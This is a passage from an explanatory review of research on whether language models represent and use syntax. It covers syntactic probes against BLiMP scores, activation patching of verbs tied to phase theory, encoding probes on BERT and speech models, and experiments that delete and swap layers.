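*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with higher syntactic probe scores make fewer grammatical errors, as one might expect if models rely on the syntax that probes recover. It covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, seven encoders and four that combine both designs.

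For each model, they trained three kinds of probe to find the links in a dependency parse and chose the best layer. They then tested the model on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "The branches close", and an unacceptable one, such as "The branches closes". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

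None of the three probes significantly predicted the overall BLiMP score. Models that scored ten points higher on the standard structural probe scored on average 1.3 points higher on BLiMP ($p = 0.117$), and the probe explained about 5% of the variation between models. The relationship was almost exactly zero for the probe that identifies the word each word depends on.

The researchers also tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that probe scores were significantly related to only one, whether a word such as "herself" matches the noun it refers to. Even this may be a coincidence, since a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are without using grammar, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. Probe scores did not predict performance on subject–verb agreement, where a link between subject and verb should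 be especially useful.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared individual sentences within each model. In four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the most important link, such as the one from subject to verb. In three of these sets, for most models, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in roughly 40–60% of pairs. Across all 67 sets, only eight had significantly better parses for the pairs that models got right, even though a set counted if this held in at least five models.

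These results show that a probe score can't replace a direct test of grammar. They do not show that models ignore syntax, because two models could both depend on it but store it in forms that differ in how easily a linear probe can read them. The overall comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a modest relationship. A standard calculation from the reported figures gives a 95% interval of −0.4 to 3.0 BLiMP points per ten points of probe score.

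### Moving a verb from one sentence to another

A 2026 study provides evidence that syntactic information does affect later processing. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, studied 13 base decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

| Question | Predicted distance, "what" to "him/he" | Predicted distance, "him/he" to "eat/ate" |
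|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | baseline | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | longer | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | longest | shorter |

In all three questions, the first pair of words is two links apart in the dependency parse, and the second pair is one link apart. A structural probe that recovered only the parse would therefore measure the same distances in all three.

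The predictions come from phase theory, part of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist account of grammar. In this theory, a sentence is made of units called phases, and most of a phase is closed to outside operations once the phase is complete. In "he ate", the subject and verb share a complete clause, which counts as a phase. In "him to eat", a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", and no complete clause contains both. Chen and Chin also assume that words in the same phase have more similar vectors.

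In all 13 models, the probe distance between subject and verb was shorter than the baseline in "think" questions and longer in "expect" questions, at most layers. The differences were modest, roughly 5–20% of the baseline distance. Other features of the sentences could have caused them, such as the extra word in "him to eat" or the tensed verb in "he ate".

To rule these out, the researchers used activation patching:

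1. Run the model on "What did she think he ate?" and save the vector for "think" at an early layer.
2. Run it on "What did she expect him to eat?", replacing the vector for "expect" with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run, and measure the probe distances between the unchanged words.
4. Repeat in the opposite direction, moving "expect" into the "think" question.

Moving "think" into the "expect" question should increase the distance from "what" to "him" and reduce the distance from "him" to "eat". Moving "expect" into the "think" question should do the reverse. All four predictions held in eight of the 13 models, and in 11, both predictions held for at least one direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, one model in 16 would match all four. Swapping verbs that take the same kind of clause produced smaller changes with no consistent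 direction.

The patch therefore changed how later layers represented the clause, although the measured words stayed the same. This is one kind of dependence a pipeline would need, since information about one word shapes a later representation of structure. But the patch replaces the verb's whole vector, and it worked best at layer 1, where this is close to replacing the word itself, so it does not isolate a syntactic label that one step passes to the next.

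Chen and Chin also measured the effect on a probe rather than on the model's answers, and they leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on this structure, so their results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. Patching can also measure effects on behaviour. In Lu, Wang and Huang's experiment, the layer where patching best repaired answers was higher after instruction tuning.

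### Predicting vectors from linguistic features

A probe's score also gives no indication of how much of a vector a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from linguistic features. Its error is the share of variation it fails to explain:

$$UV = \frac{\text{squared prediction errors}}{\text{total squared variation}} = 1 - R^2$$

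A feature's contribution is the rise in error when the probe is retrained without it. If the error is 0.40 with all features, 0.44 without syntax and 0.60 without word identity, then syntax contributes 0.04 and word identity 0.20. Each contribution includes only what the other features cannot supply, so a POS tag's contribution excludes anything the word alone predicts.

Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT and to speech models. Word identity, represented by context-free word vectors, contributed more than syntax at every layer of BERT. Syntax also contributed independently, so the success of syntax probes on BERT doesn't come entirely from recognising words. However, the syntactic features included a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, along with POS tags, dependency labels and tree depth. BERT receives each word's position as input, so some of the contribution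 from syntax may have little to do with grammar.

The two kinds of probe disagreed widely on one speech model trained to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the model's top layers better than the baseline, but removing information about those sounds from the encoding probe barely raised its error.

A model can use a feature even if that feature's contribution is small. In the earlier example with $p$ and $b$, the number for a plural subject could account for a tiny share of the vector's variation and still determine whether every verb is singular or plural. The encoding probe measures how prominent a feature is, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

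### Deleting and swapping layers

In a classical pipeline, a parser that needs POS tags cannot run before the tagger. If a transformer worked the same way, with one step in each layer, deleting a layer would disable every step that depended on it, and swapping two layers would make one of them run before its input existed.

The residual stream makes a transformer more flexible. If $f$ and $g$ are what two neighbouring layers add to a vector $x$, then

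$$\text{normal: } x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \qquad \text{swapped: } x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

The results are nearly the same if neither layer depends much on what the other adds, but they differ if $g$ needs the output of $f$.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changing the first layer was disastrous in every model, and swapping the last two was similarly harmful in some. The middle layers were much less sensitive, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

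This counts against a pipeline with one indispensable step per layer. It is weaker evidence against a looser version in which a step can be spread over several of the models' 12 to 48 layers. An average over ordinary text can also hide the loss of a particular step. If only 5% of next tokens depended on coreference, a model could completely lose the ability to resolve it and still keep about 95% of its predictions. To detect this, researchers would have to delete a layer and test each linguistic task separately.

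Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages instead:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join tokens into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build up features such as word meaning | probe scores rise towards the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into likely next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
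| Residual sharpening | remove unlikely tokens | neurons that suppress tokens become common |

This scheme doesn't give the steps of the classical pipeline separate stages or an order. POS tagging, parsing and the rest would mostly belong to the first two stages. The second stage also illustrates the difference between decoding information and using it. A probe could best tell whether "bank" meant a riverbank or a business from the middle layers' vectors, but when the researchers fed those vectors directly into the output layer, the predictions were still very uncertain.

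Later studies made larger changes. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) shuffled long stretches of middle layers with surprisingly little effect. In a 32-layer model, running layers 17 to 27 in parallel instead of in sequence raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.1 points. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that each layer builds more complex features from those in the layers below.

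*No Free Swap* (2026) extended the swaps to non-neighbouring layers. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, most swaps among layers 3 to 12 changed the predictions only slightly, while any swap involving the first or last layer changed them greatly. Earlier research found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers, so the interchangeable layers overlap with those where one would expect a parsing step.

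Some boundaries between layers do matter. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped or repeated blocks of layers in Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. Accuracy collapsed when a block combined layers from before and after layer 6, but repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. If those layers had already completed a task, repeating them would normally not help, so the improvement fits gradual refinement better than a sequence of completed tasks.

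The first half of a model may still contain steps that depend on each other. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the computations in later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed them little, while skipping an early layer changed them much more. This is compatible with early layers building on one another's results, but the experiment does not identify what they pass on. It could be POS tags, the identity of a name, or something with no counterpart in the classical pipeline.
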